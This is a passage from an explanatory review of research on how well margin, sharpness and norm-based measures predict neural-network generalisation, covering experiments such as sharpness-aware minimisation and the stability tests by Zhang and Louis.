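If the loss reaches zero, every example has exactly its target margin, and the norms to divide by are known in advance.

"Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin" first reproduced the contrast that Bartlett and colleagues had found between true and random labels. It trained two networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, one with true labels and one with random labels, without controlling the weights. After division by spectral complexity, the network with true labels had larger margins, and its test accuracy was 81% against 8.3% for the other. A second experiment fixed the layer norms and raised the target margin to 100 for the random labels, leaving it at 1 for the true labels. The network with random labels then had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was only 10%, against 81% for the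 network with true labels.

This doesn't refute the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which can be true but loose. A network that is wrong on 90% of new digits must have a bound of at least 90%. The true-label network had smaller normalised margins, so its bound was even higher, although its test error was only 19%.

Farhang and colleagues also produced pairs of networks with nearly the same normalised margins but different test accuracy. Both networks in a pair learned the same 500 digits to the same target margin, but one also had to learn 1,000 digits with random labels, which made it much less accurate on the test set. In another experiment, they drew random weights until a network fit five training digits, then trained a second network by gradient descent to match its margins. Over 1,000 such pairs at each network width, the two methods produced networks with different average test accuracy.

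In a standard training setup, however, Farhang and colleagues found that test performance closely followed the target margin when they varied it. They also found that averaging the predictions of many small-margin networks lowered the test error, which suggests that much of each network's error is specific to that network. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the normalised margin affects accuracy under ordinary training. They also show that it doesn't determine accuracy, although the counterexamples needed random labels or randomly drawn weights.

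### Adding a margin term to the loss

A simpler approach is to reward larger margins during ordinary training. Elsayed and colleagues did this in 2018 with distance margins. A recent version, by Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, uses the logit margin m:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − m)² + 0.5 · D

D measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly blurred or has a little noise added. The margin term is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1. An example with a margin of 0.4 adds 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 to the loss, and a misclassified one with a margin of −1 adds 0.4.

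Khazem fine-tuned pretrained networks with this loss. With ResNet-50, test accuracy rose from 87.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100. Compared with plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, mixup and another common loss, it gave the best accuracy in 27 of 38 combinations of dataset and architecture. It did less well on the smallest network and roughly doubled the training time. The paper reports no results on ImageNet.

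Most of these gains may not come from the margin. Khazem tested each term separately on CIFAR-100 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network:

| Loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.53% |
| With the margin term | 75.89% |
| With the consistency term | 76.21% |
| With both | 77.65% |

By itself, the margin term added 0.36 points, which could be chance, since repeated ResNet-50 runs on the same dataset had a standard deviation of at least 0.7 points. It added 1.44 points when the consistency term was already in use. The effect may be small partly because cross-entropy already pushes most training margins well above 1, so the margin term acts only on the few hard examples.

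The paper also reports that the average logit margin on test images rose by 58% while the logits grew by only about 5%, so larger logits don't fully explain the increase. But it gives the same margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, so at least one of these pairs is probably a mistake.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

For sharpness, the main experiment is a training method that many people now use. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Each training step has four parts:

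1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a small distance ρ along the gradient, to a point where the loss is higher.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them using this second gradient.

The table gives test error with standard training and with sharpness-aware minimisation. AutoAugment is a strong form of data augmentation.

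| Network and data | Standard | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, AutoAugment | 15.8% | 13.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, 1,800 epochs | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.4% | 19.2% |

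Sharpness-aware training lowered the error in every comparison. On ImageNet, the improvement was greater for larger networks. On CIFAR-100, training for 1,800 epochs instead of 200 slightly raised the error of standard training and slightly lowered the error of sharpness-aware training.

These results show that the method works, but lower sharpness may not be the reason, because the method changes every update during training. It also doesn't minimise the quantities that people usually measure afterwards. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) points out that the practical algorithm penalises an approximation of the part of worst-case sharpness due to the loss gradient, not the part due to the Hessian's top eigenvalue.

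### Lower curvature without better accuracy

Kaur and colleagues then tested whether held-out accuracy reliably improves when the top eigenvalue falls. They changed common training settings one or two at a time and trained each network to 99% training accuracy. Most of the networks were versions of VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The dropout tests used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

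| Change | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size in proportion | falls | about the same |
| Larger ρ in sharpness-aware training, small batches | falls | rises |
| Larger ρ in sharpness-aware training, large batches | falls | falls slightly |
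| Dropout raised to 0.2 | falls | rises slightly |
| Dropout raised from 0.1 to 0.7 | falls | falls |
| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | about the same | rises |
| Batch normalisation added, low learning rate | about the same | falls |

Small-batch results are consistent with the usual view that flatter minima generalize better. With large batches, the top Hessian eigenvalue settles near 2 divided by the learning rate, so it predicts held-out accuracy only where a higher learning rate improves accuracy. Some small-batch networks were also much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar top eigenvalues.

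As an exception, a larger ρ in sharpness-aware training improved accuracy even with large batches when the VGG network included batch normalisation. This result comes from a single random seed.

Each of these changes affects more than curvature. Heavy dropout, for instance, might help by flattening the loss but do more harm in some other way. The experiments show that the top eigenvalue often ranks networks badly when training settings differ, but they can't show that flatness has no effect. Kaur and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. They also didn't scale the eigenvalue by the size of the weights, as magnitude-aware sharpness does.

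In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) trained DenseNet, a convolutional network with many skip connections, on CIFAR-100 with and without a penalty on the weights. Without the penalty, larger batches gave larger top eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, a measure of sharpness, as Keskar and colleagues claimed. But the networks trained with the penalty tended to have larger eigenvalues than those trained without it, and still did better on new data.

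### Flat solutions that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma study a task simple enough for exact proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They train small ReLU networks with one hidden layer using squared loss, and measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

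If the network fits every training label exactly, the trace is twice the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training inputs. If the hidden units have constant terms (biases), each squared length is at least 2√(d + 1), so with d = 30 the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3.

Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four active hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, and is right on every possible input. The other has one hidden unit per training example, and each unit responds only to its own example, so the network outputs zero for any input outside the training set. With 100 training examples, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Both networks are as flat as possible because in each one exactly one unit responds to each training example. Sharpness doesn't depend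 on whether that unit would also respond to new inputs.

Without biases, a unit can't respond to only one example in this way, and the flattest networks all generalise once there are somewhat more training examples than input dimensions. Wen and colleagues also ran sharpness-aware minimisation, one example at a time, on four architectures with d = 30 and 100 examples.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does sharpness-aware training generalise? |
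|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, sharpness-aware training found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but did much worse on new inputs. The most surprising result is in the last row, for the network with layer normalisation, which here divides the hidden units' outputs by their overall length. Some of the flattest networks of this type memorise, yet sharpness-aware training found one that generalises. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method must do something helpful besides lowering sharpness, though they don't know what. The task is artificial, and Vardhan and colleagues have argued that constructions with two-valued inputs don't carry over to Gaussian ones, but the result still shows that a method designed to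 reduce sharpness can succeed for other reasons.

### Changing the training and watching the measure

The reverse test is to change the training in a way that hardly affects accuracy and see whether the measure also changes little. Zhang and Louis ran this test on many measures. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 FashionMNIST images and computed the path norm for each training set size.

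| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 at first | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | around 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at first | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Changing only the optimiser altered the path norm by a factor of up to about a million but barely affected the test error. Dividing the norm by the margin shifted the curves but didn't make them agree.

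After interpolation, the norm fell with stochastic gradient descent and rose with Adam. At a learning rate of 0.01, interpolation came at about epoch 27 with stochastic gradient descent and epoch 114 with Adam. With Adam at 0.001, the norm fell quickly at first and rose moderately after interpolation.

The learning rate can reverse how the path norm changes as labels get noisier. Zhang and Louis corrupted an increasing share of the labels in a set of 10,000 images. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of corrupted labels grew. At 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose as that share grew.

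The inverse margin was steadier: with either optimiser, it fell early in training and then stayed almost constant, ending slightly higher with Adam. It was less stable when the amount of data changed. For ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 using Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it stopped falling for a while as the training set grew, with no matching change in accuracy.

A PAC-Bayes measure, which combines the weight norm with the noise the weights can tolerate, varied less than the path norm when the optimiser changed. But its values were nearly identical for a ResNet-50 trained with the same settings on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors were clearly different.

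Zhang and Louis compared measures by taking pairs of training runs whose test errors differed by at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points and computing the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. A score of 0.69 means the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with similar test error. They varied the learning rate, optimiser and stopping rule on two datasets and three architectures, with eight random seeds per setting. Path norms and spectral measures were very unstable, while PAC-Bayes measures that scale the noise to each weight were steadier than ordinary PAC-Bayes measures. A good predictor must be stable, but stability is far from enough, since even a plain count of the weights, which doesn't change at all, scored a perfect 0.

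Zhang and Louis also prove that training can make the weights larger without changing any prediction. Some networks with normalisation layers compute the same function when all their weights are multiplied by a constant. Training such a network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives exactly the same predictions at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. With a growth factor of 1/0.9995 per step, the second network's weights are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps. The two networks will differ on exactly those measures that depend on the size of the weights.

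Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when an optimiser changes what a network learns, but only if the predictions or the test error change as well. Their tests are stricter than some practical uses require. Someone comparing networks trained with the same optimiser, learning rate and dataset doesn't need the path norm to have the same scale in other settings. But people often want a predictor to help them choose the optimiser or learning rate.

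### A bound based on functions

The alternative that Zhang and Louis favour doesn't use the trained weights. It starts from P, the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights would label the whole training set correctly. With two classes and n training examples, the bound on the test error ε is

−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln(n) + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are small allowed probabilities of failure. Suppose n is 10,000 and both are 0.05. If P is e^−1000, the bound is about 9.7%. If the labels are harder to fit and P is e^−3000, it rises to about 26%. An architecture that is more likely to produce the right labels by chance therefore gets a better guarantee.

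In the experiments, this bound was close to the test error. It ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, rose smoothly as more labels were corrupted, and fell with more training data at about the right rate.

Since P depends only on the architecture and the data, the bound stays the same whatever the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. It therefore can't help choose between two networks of the same architecture trained on the same images. Strictly, the bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the network that training found. Computing P also requires approximating the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches extremely wide networks, which leaves out how real networks learn new features from data. Zhang and Louis use the bound as a reference for testing other measures and accept that it can't replace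 them.

### Why a useful penalty can be a poor predictor

Cheng and colleagues argue that penalising a quantity during training can improve a network in a particular setting even if networks with less of that quantity aren't consistently better across a large collection. Their example is weight decay, which often improves test accuracy although the norm of the weights is an unreliable way to compare networks, because rescaling can change it without changing any prediction. They also argue that a quantity that does rank many networks well should usually be worth penalising.

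Three invented networks show how this can happen. They share an architecture and dataset and differ only in the regularisation.

| Training | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 4 | 7% |
| Weight decay | 20 | 6% |

Penalising sharpness gives higher held-out accuracy than standard training, but the sharpest of the three networks is the most accurate. The flatter network is therefore more accurate in only one of the three pairs. MacDonald and colleagues similarly found that weight decay made networks both sharper and more accurate.

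Experiments that add a sharpness penalty compare networks trained identically except for the penalty, whereas a ranking by sharpness compares networks that may differ in learning rate, augmentation, weight decay and architecture. Any of these can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to sharpness, or raise sharpness while improving accuracy. The penalty may also improve accuracy through an effect that the trained network's sharpness doesn't reflect, as in the layer-normalisation experiment.

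A penalty is also easier to use well than a predictor, because its strength is normally tuned on validation data. If ρ = 0.05 helps and ρ = 0.2 hurts, the person training the network picks 0.05. A predictor meant to replace validation data can't be checked this way, so a badly chosen radius or normalisation can go unnoticed.
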